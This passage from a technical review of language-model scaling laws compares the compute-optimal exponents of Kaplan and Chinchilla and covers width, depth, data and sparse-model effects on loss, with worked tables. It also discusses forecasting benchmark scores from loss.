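Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best parameter count grows as the 0.73 power of compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50. With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan would make the model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times the data, while one following Hoffmann would increase both tenfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues found a lower exponent than Kaplan's group for how optimal model size grows with compute. They suspected the difference came from the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every run instead of fitting it to the length of training. Later work found that this mattered little. When Pearce and Song simulated losses for small models and left embeddings out of the parameter count, they got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which Chinchilla constants they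 used. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. These models were very small and read only 16 tokens of context, but the results agree closely with the simulation.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked at about the scale of Kaplan's experiments. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the training setup step by step, in over 900 runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The table gives the power of compute at which the best parameter count grew, on two web corpora:

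| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute used by the language-model head counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimiser tuned, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size. Leaving out the head underestimates compute by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens. This was longer than the entire best training run for some small models, so those models had to train for longer than they should have to finish it. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up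 tokens equal to the parameter count.

The two studies agree that the treatment of embeddings and the head was the largest single cause. Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem, and their simulation could not have revealed it because it calculated every loss from one formula. Porian's experiments are better evidence of how much each factor contributed, although the contributions may depend on the order in which the corrections were made.

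But the two formulas can give the same model size and still differ in how fast loss falls. The power for the best parameter count, β/(α_N + β), depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. It is 0.5 whether both are 0.35 or both are 0.2, but the compute exponent γ is 0.175 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. In Porian's tuned runs, the power was 0.50, matching Chinchilla's, but the reducible loss fell with a compute exponent of only about 0.1. So reproducing Chinchilla's model-size rule does not confirm its parameter exponent, or the width exponent derived from it.

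### Training tokens

A width or size sweep can use the same number of tokens for every model or give larger models more. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter has a size term and a data term of about 0.36 nats each. If every model in a sweep gets the same number of tokens, the data term is constant, so the fit includes it in the loss floor and gives an exponent of 0.35. If tokens rise in proportion to parameters, both terms shrink as models grow, and the fitted exponent is about 0.36, with a coefficient roughly twice as large. With the original Chinchilla constants, the data term falls more slowly, and the combined exponent near 1 billion parameters would be about 0.31.

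If all models are trained at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, researchers also can't tell how much of the loss comes from each. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs at one ratio and used them to predict the loss of runs at other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 78% of the variation in loss and Kaplan's for 50%.

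The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much data it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on the Farseer runs, which combine 25 model sizes with up to 512 billion training tokens. They estimated the slope of the loss surface at each point. The gain from an extra parameter grew as about the 0.13 power of the number of tokens, so it was about 35% larger with ten times the data. They therefore proposed the formula

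L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^q

which is Chinchilla's when q is 1. With unlimited data, the reducible loss falls as N^(−αq), so one has to multiply α by q before comparing it with a Chinchilla exponent.

On a second set of runs, the new formula reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for three models that were larger than those in the fit and trained on more data. On Farseer, it reduced the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%, across seven models. With so few models, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the formula did better on both sets.

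Videau's slopes also give a rough estimate of the width exponent without requiring an estimate of the loss floor, because the floor is constant and doesn't affect the slopes. The gain from an extra parameter fell as about N^(−1.3), which corresponds to a parameter exponent of 0.3. Width is proportional to depth in the Farseer models, so k is 3 if N excludes embeddings, and the width exponent is about 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Rounding alone allows any value from 0.75 to 1.05, and the estimate again includes the effect of depth.

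### Learning rates and optimisers

Wide models usually need lower learning rates. Each output of a layer is a sum of contributions from m weights, and Adam, the most common optimiser, changes each weight by an amount that depends mostly on the learning rate. If the changes all push the output in the same direction, their total effect is proportional to m times the learning rate. To keep that effect constant as m grows, the learning rate has to fall as 1/m.

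Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, built this idea into the maximal update parametrization, a set of rules for how initial weights and learning rates should change with width in each type of layer. Under these rules, a base learning rate that works well for a narrow model also works well for a wide one. They tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to one with 6.7 billion, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. Everett and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, tested three optimisers and four parametrizations on models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. They found that learning rates could also transfer under the other parametrizations if each layer had a suitable rule. The exponents in their title describe how the learning rate should change with width, not how the loss changes.

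Tuning the learning rate can change the exponent. In Pearce and Song's experiments with tiny models, the best parameter count grew as the 0.58 power of compute when every model used the same learning rate, and as the 0.49 power when each used the best of four learning rates.

The effect of poor settings on a width exponent depends on which models have them. In the earlier example, the true law is 1.8 + 800/m and the widths are 512, 1,024 and 2,048. If a bad learning rate adds 0.1 nats to the loss of the narrowest model, the estimated exponent rises from 1 to 1.17. If it adds 0.1 nats to the widest model's loss, the estimate rises to 1.43. The same increase for the middle model would lower the estimate below 1. Tuning only the largest model, or only the smallest, could therefore produce an exponent that reflects the tuning more than the effect of width.

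Porian and colleagues show that errors of this size are realistic. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss of their smallest runs by up to 0.5 nats but made little difference to the largest. One setting they tuned was β₂, which controls how many past steps AdamW, a version of Adam, averages over to estimate the typical size of a gradient. The usual value of 0.95 worked poorly with small batches, where gradients are noisy, and values of 0.99 or 0.999 did better. With the tuned settings, a power law with a floor fitted the compute curve and extrapolated well. In most of the earlier setups it extrapolated poorly, so a curve that extrapolates well may be a sign of good tuning.

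### Tokenizers and sparse layers

Kaplan and colleagues warn that the coefficients in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer. A change of units alone would leave the exponent as it was. But vocabulary size also affects the parameter count, and that can change the parameter exponent a good deal. Consider a family that runs from a width of 512 with 8 layers to a width of 4,096 with 64 layers, and suppose its width exponent is exactly 1:

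| Parameters counted | Smallest model | Largest model | k | Parameter exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings left out | 25 million | 12.9 billion | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| With a vocabulary of 32,000 | 42 million | 13.0 billion | 2.76 | 0.36 |
| With a vocabulary of 256,000 | 156 million | 13.9 billion | 2.16 | 0.46 |

The parameter exponent rises from 0.33 to 0.46 even though the effect of width is unchanged. When N includes embeddings, it is not an exact power of m, so these values of k are averages over the range. Schaeffer and colleagues found a related weakness in the Chinchilla analysis: additive errors in the parameter counts can make the best ratio of tokens to parameters appear to change with compute.

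Sparse models, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward weights, have two parameter counts. The total count includes every expert (a group of feed-forward weights), while the active count includes only the experts that a given token uses. If the number of experts stays fixed as the models grow, both counts rise at the same rate and give the same exponent. If the number of experts and the depth both grow in proportion to width, while each token still uses a fixed number of experts, the active count grows as the cube of the width and the total count approaches the fourth power. The exponent for active parameters is then a third of the width exponent, and the exponent for total parameters is about a quarter of it.

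### Training data

Superposition theory predicts nearly the same width exponent for most kinds of text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues have the most useful evidence on this, though they studied parameter count rather than width. They trained 88 models on each of six corpora, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and the same architecture and training settings throughout. They fitted each corpus with their own formula, which combines the size and data terms, and with the additive Chinchilla formula:

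| Corpus | Parameter exponent, combined terms | Floor | Parameter exponent, additive terms | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama | 0.40 | 1.97 | 0.44 | 2.01 |
| FineWeb | 0.41 | 2.17 | 0.43 | 2.15 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.41 | 1.97 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 0.42 | 1.53 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics) | 0.45 | 1.32 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| StarCoder (code) | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

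The four general corpora have very similar exponents under either formula, and code and mathematics have higher ones. The choice of formula matters about as much as the choice of corpus, since switching formulas raises the exponent for code from 0.45 to 0.55 on the same data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared corpora directly, by a method they call loss-to-loss prediction. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training corpora, and fitted

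L₁ − E₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ

where L₀ and L₁ are the two losses and E₀ and E₁ their floors. If L₀ − E₀ falls as a power of model size, then L₁ − E₁ does too, and κ is the ratio of the two exponents. Across all pairs of corpora, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. Both extremes came from SlimPajama and StarCoder, depending on which one the group was predicting. The multiplier K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. This broadly supports Liu and Gore's view that data mainly change the coefficient, but κ was far enough from 1 that assuming a straight line gave noticeably worse predictions for larger models. Superposition theory could allow a higher exponent for code if its features have very unequal frequencies, which the group did not measure. Errors in the estimated floors could also account for some of the difference.

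With this method, the group translated an existing scaling law to a new corpus using only eight models trained on it. The translated law explained about 99% of the variation in loss across all 88 models, while a law fitted to those eight models alone explained between 45% and 98%. The translated curves also predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times the compute of any model in the fit.

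All these parameter exponents are higher than Chinchilla's 0.35. Each model's width is 64 times its depth, so k is 3 without embeddings and roughly 2.5 with them. The width exponent is then between 1.0 and 1.35 for the general corpora and between 1.1 and 1.65 for code. This is only modest evidence against a universal value of exactly 1, because all the models had the same learning rate of 0.001, which probably did not suit the smallest and largest equally well.

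The exponent also depends on the test text. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, κ was only 0.36 for the loss on correct answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If the reducible training loss fell as 1/m, the reducible loss on those answers would fall as m^(−0.36).

Two studies give different exponents for the same corpus, OpenWebText2. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek found that the best parameter count grew as the 0.58 power of compute and attributed this to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues found an exponent of 0.52. They suggest that DeepSeek's runs repeated the data, since the corpus has only about 30 billion tokens.

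### Published exponents

The table lists the main estimates, with loss floors in nats per token. Fits with a separate term for tokens or depth estimate that variable's effect instead of holding it fixed.

| Study | Variable | Exponent | Floor | Range | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Parameters, without embeddings | 0.076 | None | 768 to 1.5 billion | Corpus; training close to convergence |
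| Kaplan and colleagues | Compute | 0.050 | None | Eight orders of magnitude | Corpus; best model size, adjusted to small batches |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Parameters | 0.34 | 1.69 | Under 70 million to over 16 billion | Corpus; tokens have their own term |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Parameters | 0.35 | 1.82 | Chinchilla runs | Corpus; tokens have their own term |
| Pearce and Song | Compute | 0.155 or 0.178 | 1.69 or 1.82 | Derived from the two fits above | Best split between parameters and tokens |
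| Porian and colleagues | Compute | About 0.1 | Fitted | 5 to 901 million parameters | Corpus; best model size, tuned settings |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | Parameters | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.85 to 2.17 | 20 million to 1.7 billion | Learning rate; ratio of width to depth; tokens have their own term |
| Videau and colleagues | Parameters | About 0.3, from slopes | Not needed | 100 million to 6.4 billion | Tokens; ratio of width to depth |
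| Liu and colleagues | Width | 0.91 | 16 constants | 512 to 9,216 | Test texts only |
| Liu and colleagues | Width, converted from parameters | 0.88 | As in the refit | Chinchilla models | Corpus; depth rises with width |
| Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues | Width | 0.98 | Fitted | Chinchilla runs | Corpus; depth and tokens have their own terms |
| *The Depth Delusion*, fitted above | Width | About 0.8 | 2.76 | 256 to 1,536 | 16 layers; 6.4 billion tokens; learning rate |

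## What a larger model buys in loss

With a width exponent of 1, doubling a model's width halves the width term of the loss. If depth doubles too, the model has eight times as many parameters, and if training tokens grow in proportion, training takes 64 times the compute. The eightfold increase in tokens cuts a data term with an exponent of 0.30 by 46%, because 8^−0.30 is 0.54, but the loss floor stays the same throughout.

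### A worked case

The formula below is an illustration and not a fit:

L = 1.8 + 410/m + 3.2/ℓ + 425/D^0.30

The exponents are rounded from the split fit to the Chinchilla runs. The width coefficient is 128 times the depth coefficient, as in Liu and Gore's estimate. Their sizes are chosen so that a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter has about the same size and data terms as in the refitted Chinchilla formula. Each row of the table doubles the width and depth of the row above and keeps 20 tokens per parameter, so it takes 64 times the compute:

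| Width | Layers | Parameters | Tokens | Width term | Depth term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.299 | 2.40 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 12.9 billion | 258 billion | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.160 | 2.11 |
| 8,192 | 128 | 103 billion | 2.1 trillion | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.086 | 1.96 |
| 16,384 | 256 | 825 billion | 16.5 trillion | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.046 | 1.88 |

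The data term is the largest reducible term in every row. Its share of the reducible loss rises from half in the smallest model to 55% in the largest, because it falls a little more slowly than the other two terms. Halving the whole reducible loss therefore takes about 80 times the compute instead of 64.

The first step lowers the loss by 0.29 nats, the second by 0.15 and the third by 0.08. In the last row, the floor is 96% of the total loss. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit raised the estimated Chinchilla floor by 0.13 nats, which is more than the 0.08 nats of reducible loss that remain. So we can use the formula to predict the next improvement in loss fairly well, but not to estimate with any confidence how much improvement is left.

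### Widening alone

Suppose a developer has 64 times the compute of the smallest model in the table. The reducible loss depends on how the developer spends it:

| Use of the extra compute | Width | Layers | Tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width only | 16,384 | 32 | 32 billion | 0.42 |
| Tokens only | 2,048 | 32 | 2.1 trillion | 0.39 |
| Width and depth | 8,192 | 128 | 32 billion | 0.37 |
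| Width, depth and tokens | 4,096 | 64 | 258 billion | 0.31 |

Widening the model alone is the worst choice. It cuts the width term from 0.2 to 0.025 nats, but the other 0.4 nats remain however wide the model gets.

Widening a model stops being the best use of extra compute when adding layers or tokens would lower the loss more. At fixed depth and tokens, compute grows as the square of the width, so using 1% more compute to widen the model increases its width by 0.5% and reduces the width term by 0.5%. The same compute reduces the depth term by 1% if used for layers, or the data term by 0.3% if used for tokens. In the smallest model, these changes lower the loss by 0.0010, 0.0010 and 0.0009 nats, so the three uses are about equally good. After one doubling of width alone, further widening lowers the loss by only 0.0005 nats, while adding layers or tokens lowers it by as much as before.

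The return from reducing a term depends on the term's size multiplied by its exponent, divided by how quickly compute grows with the term's variable. The largest term is therefore not always the best one to reduce, and the data term gives a slightly smaller return than the depth term even though it starts three times as large.

### When text runs out

The worked case assumes that the developer can find eight times as much text each time it doubles the model's width and depth. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports training its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. With that much text, the largest model in the worked case would have about 0.037 nats each of data loss and size-related loss. Doubling its width and depth again would take 264 trillion tokens and cut the reducible loss by 48%.

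If the supply of text stays at 33 trillion tokens, the same doubling takes only 8 times the compute but cuts the reducible loss by just 25%. A second doubling brings the total compute to 64 times the original and the total reduction to 37%. No increase in model size can remove more than half of the reducible loss, because the data term remains. Training on the same text several times could lower that term somewhat, but the coefficients come from runs on mostly fresh text, so they would overstate the benefit.

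With a shortage of text, each step therefore takes less compute and is less effective. The shortage also changes the best use of the compute, since a developer who can't get more text has to choose between width, depth and better use of the existing text.

### Whether width scaling is becoming inefficient

Liu and colleagues regard scaling by width as increasingly inefficient, but an inverse-width law has no point at which widening suddenly becomes inefficient. Judging its efficiency requires comparing widening with other ways to use the compute. For example, widening is a worse choice than deepening if a model is already too wide for its depth.

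We can check this against the published configurations. The last column below gives 12m²ℓ, the parameter count of a standard dense model with the same width and depth, in which every token uses all the weights.

| Model | Layers | Width | Width ÷ depth | Total parameters | Active parameters | 12m²ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 64 | 9,216 | 144 | 66 billion | All | 65 billion |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 128 | 175 billion | All | 174 billion |
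| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 130 | 405 billion | All | 406 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 38 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 6,144 | 79 | 753 billion | About 40 billion | 35 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 | 95 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 9 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 38 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | 77 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 57 billion |

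SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* uses the configuration of GLM-5.2 for its successor, GLM-5.3. The active parameter count is the developer's figure for GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series.

Large dense models don't fit Liu and colleagues' observation that models above 70 billion parameters grew mainly in depth. Between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, width doubled from 8,192 to 16,384, while depth rose from 80 to 126 layers. Widening multiplied the parameter count by 4 and deepening by about 1.6. OPT comes closer, with depth rising 50% and width 33% between the 66- and 175-billion-parameter versions, but widening still added more parameters because their number grows as the square of the width. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues also found, in the later paper on depth, that the three largest GPT-3 models kept width in proportion to depth.

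The observation fits sparse models better. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Its successor K3 has 93 layers and the same width. DeepSeek changed neither number between V3 and V4-Pro. All five sparse models in the table are narrower than OPT-66B, although the largest has 42 times as many parameters.

Liu and Gore's formula gives only a weak reason to favour depth. All the models in the table have a width-to-depth ratio above the estimated optimum of 64, but loss rises slowly away from that optimum. At GPT-3's ratio of 128, the size-related loss is 6% higher than for the best shape with the same parameter count, or about 0.004 nats higher with the illustrative coefficients. Developers also have to consider running costs and hardware efficiency, so their choice of width is poor evidence about the loss curve.

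### Sparse models

A sparse model can gain parameters without becoming wider. Each layer of V4-Pro has one expert that every token uses and 384 others, from which a router chooses six per token. Each expert contains three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, so the experts in all 61 layers hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek could double the number of experts without making the model's vectors any longer.

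The active parameter count is more closely related to a model's width and depth than the total count is. In the table, the active count is between 1 and 1.8 times the dense parameter count for the same width and depth.

The split formula has no term for experts. V3 and V4-Pro have the same width and depth, so it gives them the same size-related loss, even though V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters. The additional experts probably do reduce the loss. The formula comes from dense Chinchilla models, whose feed-forward blocks grow in step with width, so its width term may include some of the benefit of larger blocks, although superposition theory attributes the term to the length of the vectors alone.

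Sparse models could help separate these explanations. Researchers could increase the number of experts while keeping width, depth and training data fixed, then repeat the experiment at several widths. If interference between feature vectors causes the width term, adding experts should lower the loss to a level that still depends on width, and the width-dependent part should shrink roughly as 1/m. If feed-forward capacity causes most of the term, adding experts should remove much of the difference in loss between narrow and wide models.

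It's also unclear which width to use for V4-Pro, because its hyper-connections carry four vectors of 7,168 numbers between layers instead of one. If m were the total, 28,672, the 1/m term would be a quarter as large. But each layer's input is a weighted combination of the four vectors, which has only 7,168 numbers, so features would still have to share that smaller space there.

Kimi's model card for K3 lists a width of 7,168 for the attention layers but a latent dimension of 3,584 for the experts. The parameter count is consistent with experts whose inputs and outputs have the smaller dimension, since 896 experts in each of 92 layers, with three 3,584 × 3,072 matrices per expert, come to 2.72 trillion weights. If interference matters inside the experts, K3's relevant width may be half the stated 7,168.

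Sparsity also makes it harder to tell whether a model has had enough data. V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio of 20, but only 21 per total parameter, almost exactly at that ratio. A formula for dense models can't be used to decide which count is the right one.

### Better exponents and better coefficients

A newer model can outperform an older one despite being smaller, as V4-Flash and V3.2 show. V3.2 has the same width and depth as V3. V4-Flash is narrower and shallower, and has less than half the parameters. With the illustrative coefficients, its size-related loss would be 0.17 nats, compared with 0.11 for V3.2, so a formula that kept those coefficients fixed would have predicted that V3.2 was better. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests of the two models before any fine-tuning, V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. DeepSeek credits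 better architecture, data and training, but the tests can't separate those causes, and benchmark scores are not a direct measure of loss.

An improvement in method can lower the coefficient of a loss term, which reduces the term by the same percentage at every size. Or it can raise the exponent, in which case the benefit grows with size. To compare the two, one has to choose a size at which the methods with different exponents start out equal. The table starts from the width term of the worked case and matches them at a width of 2,048:

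| Width | Original term | Coefficient 20% lower | Exponent of 1.05 | Exponent of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.2000 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| 4,096 | 0.1000 | 0.0800 | 0.0966 | 0.0933 |
| 8,192 | 0.0500 | 0.0400 | 0.0467 | 0.0435 |
| 16,384 | 0.0250 | 0.0200 | 0.0225 | 0.0203 |

The lower coefficient gives the smallest loss throughout this range, which extends to the width of Llama 3 405B. The exponent of 1.10 matches that loss at a width of about 19,000. If depth grew in proportion to width, a model that wide would have 800 times the parameters of the 2,048-wide one. The exponent of 1.05 doesn't match it until a width of about 178,000. A higher exponent always gives a lower loss at a large enough width, but here that width is beyond any model in the table of configurations.

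Developers often describe improvements as reductions in the compute needed. Kimi (2026), announcing K3, credits its new architecture and refined training and data recipes for a gain over K2 in "overall scaling efficiency", which the model card puts at about 2.5 times. If this means that K3's methods reach any given loss with 2.5 times less compute, they lower the coefficient of the loss curve and leave its exponent unchanged. In the worked case, reducible loss falls with a compute exponent of about 0.16, so this gain would lower reducible loss by about 13% at a given compute budget. Raising the exponent from 0.16 to about 0.19 would achieve the same reduction over a 64-fold increase in compute. The 2.5 figure is Moonshot's own, and it may not hold equally at every scale.

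Coefficient gains also multiply. Three successive 2.5-fold savings would together equal almost 16 times the compute, and between four and five would match doubling width and depth and scaling everything else accordingly. Researchers have usually found gains of this kind, at least since Hestness and colleagues reported that better architectures lowered error without changing the exponent.

Some proposals aim to raise the exponent. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest making layers build on one another's results instead of averaging out similar errors, and mention models that apply the same layers repeatedly as a promising direction. Suppose a new design raised the depth exponent from 1 to 3, the value their toy networks reached when learning a smooth process. If it matched the old design at 32 layers, it would cut the depth term at 64 layers from 0.050 to 0.0125 nats. The total reducible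 loss would fall by only 12%, because depth accounts for a small part of it.

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and lets later layers select from the summaries of earlier blocks, instead of receiving only their accumulated sum. This design might improve the depth exponent or only the coefficient. Finding out would require training it at several depths.

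A higher exponent for width seems less likely on ordinary text, because word frequencies are too even for the steeper law in superposition theory. The Decoder's news article *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* suggests that specialised applications with very uneven frequencies might allow it. A small improvement would also be hard to detect. An increase from 1 to 1.05 is smaller than the error of 0.08 on the width exponent from the Chinchilla runs, and it lowers the width term by only 10% over an eightfold range of widths.

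## From loss to benchmark scores

The formulas above predict how well a model will guess the next token, but developers and forecasters usually want to know how it will do on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They usually forecast the score in two steps. They first predict the future model's loss from its size and training data, then convert that loss into a score using a second curve, which they fit to the measured losses and scores of smaller existing models.

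To predict benchmark scores, some researchers use the loss on ordinary held-out text, and others use task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. Task loss is closer to what the benchmark measures, but it doesn't necessarily fall at the same rate as loss on ordinary text. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the task loss on eight benchmarks, and the parameter exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.79. Each fit used only 16 models, so these exponents can't be very precise. Still, a forecaster can't assume that a width exponent near 1 for ordinary text also applies to a particular benchmark.

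### Answers that must be entirely right

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sharp rise in score. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. The probability of producing the whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. Since loss is the negative logarithm of probability, this is

S = e^(−20L)

where S is the success rate and L is the average loss per token of the answer. At a loss of 0.10 nats the model succeeds about 14% of the time, and at 0.05 about 37%. The table extends this to a hypothetical family in which the loss on the answers halves with each doubling of width:

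| Width | Loss per answer token | Success on one token | Success on all 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.80 | 45% | Under 0.001% |
| 1,024 | 0.40 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2,048 | 0.20 | 82% | 2% |
| 4,096 | 0.10 | 90% | 14% |
| 8,192 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 16,384 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

Success on a single token improves steadily, while success on the whole answer stays close to zero for the three narrowest models and then climbs quickly. On a 100-question test, the model with a width of 2,048 would get about two right, with a 16% chance of getting none. Someone who tested only a few models could easily conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

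The scoring rule also affects the loss at which scores rise. If the model had ten independent tries at each question and needed only one correct answer, it would pass 17% of questions at a loss of 0.20 and 77% at 0.10.

These figures assume that each question has only one acceptable answer, that the model samples each token according to its probabilities, and that all questions are equally hard. In practice, people can word most answers in several ways. If the model always picked the most likely token instead of sampling, and gave every correct token a probability of about 90%, it would be right every time at a loss of 0.10. If half the questions had zero loss and half had 0.20 nats per token, the average would still be 0.10, but the success rate would be 51%. The formula doesn't require the tokens to be independent, because the model's probability for each token already takes the earlier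 ones into account.

The table also assumes that the loss on the answers can fall to zero. If each answer token had a floor of 0.02 nats, success could never exceed 67%. The assumed rate of decline matters even more. If the loss on the answers is 0.40 nats at a width of 1,024, exponents of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 give forecast success rates of 29%, 37% and 44% at a width of 8,192. But an exponent of 0.36, as in the earlier loss-to-loss comparison with school science answers, gives about 2%. Measuring how the loss on the answers falls may therefore improve the forecast more than finding a more precise width exponent for ordinary text.

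### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did far better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that they were hard to predict from small models' results.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 offered some evidence that forecasting was possible. OpenAI used smaller runs to predict the model's final loss, fitting a power law with a floor, and also predicted performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems scored by whether the model's code works. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate and extrapolated from runs with about a thousandth of the compute. The overall trend was smooth, but performance on some individual problems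 did not rise steadily with scale.

Taking the logarithm removes the sharp rise in the 20-token example, because ln S is −20L. But the average logarithm of several pass rates isn't the logarithm of their average. If a model passes one problem 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, its average pass rate is about 25%, while the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 5%. A forecast of the average logarithm is therefore not enough to forecast the average pass rate, or the reverse.

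Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden jumps can come from the choice of score and from having too few test results, as in the table above. Du and colleagues took a different view in 2024. According to the summary in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they held that researchers can predict abilities from loss only once the loss has fallen below a threshold.

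There is good evidence that some apparent jumps are steep curves measured at too few points. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that with only five models across many orders of magnitude of compute, nobody can tell a jump from a smooth but rapid rise. When they used 77 models, scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, followed smooth S-shaped curves. Curves fitted to weaker models often predicted where stronger ones would improve, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance.

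Other abilities do seem to need a minimum amount of training. Bhagia and colleagues posed the same questions in two formats. In the first, they took the answer whose text had the lowest loss as the model's choice. Small models did better than chance in this format and improved fairly steadily. In the second, the prompt listed the answers and the model had to choose a letter. Scores in this format stayed at chance early in training, rose quickly, and then improved slowly. In a 7-billion-parameter model the rapid rise came at about 70,000 training steps on every benchmark, and in a 13-billion-parameter model at about 20,000.

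Those two points are closer than they look because the larger model also trained on twice as many tokens per step. By the usual 6ND estimate, both models had used about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10²² operations when the rise came. The refitted Chinchilla formula, although fitted to different data, gives both a reducible loss of about 0.31 nats at that stage. This is roughly what Du's threshold would predict, but two models are weak evidence. The smaller models in the study all used less than a sixth of that compute, so their results gave no indication of when the rise would come.

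A smoother measure therefore helps when the model is already making progress that doesn't show in the score, as in the 20-token example. It may not help if the model has yet to learn something the test requires, such as how letters refer to the listed answers. People who need working code or a correct calculation also have good reason to care whether the whole answer is right, so the sharp rise is real for them even if a better measure would have made it predictable.

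### How errors in the two steps combine

Suppose the first step overestimates the loss by δ, and the second curve overestimates the score by ε at the true loss. For small errors, the error in the final score is about

f′(L)δ + ε

where f′(L) is the slope of the curve from loss to score. The slope is negative, since scores rise as loss falls. A steep curve magnifies errors in the loss and a flat one shrinks them. The two parts of the error can also add up or cancel.

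Bhagia and colleagues measured the errors separately. They trained 16 small models, which they call a ladder, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. The goal was to predict the scores of two much larger models from the OLMo 2 family, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 4 and 5 trillion tokens of training data from the same mixture. The whole ladder cost less than 1% of the compute of the two target models. For the second step, the group fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 saved copies of the ladder models. The table gives the relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model:

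| Benchmark | Error in task loss | Error in score, using the true loss | Error in score, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

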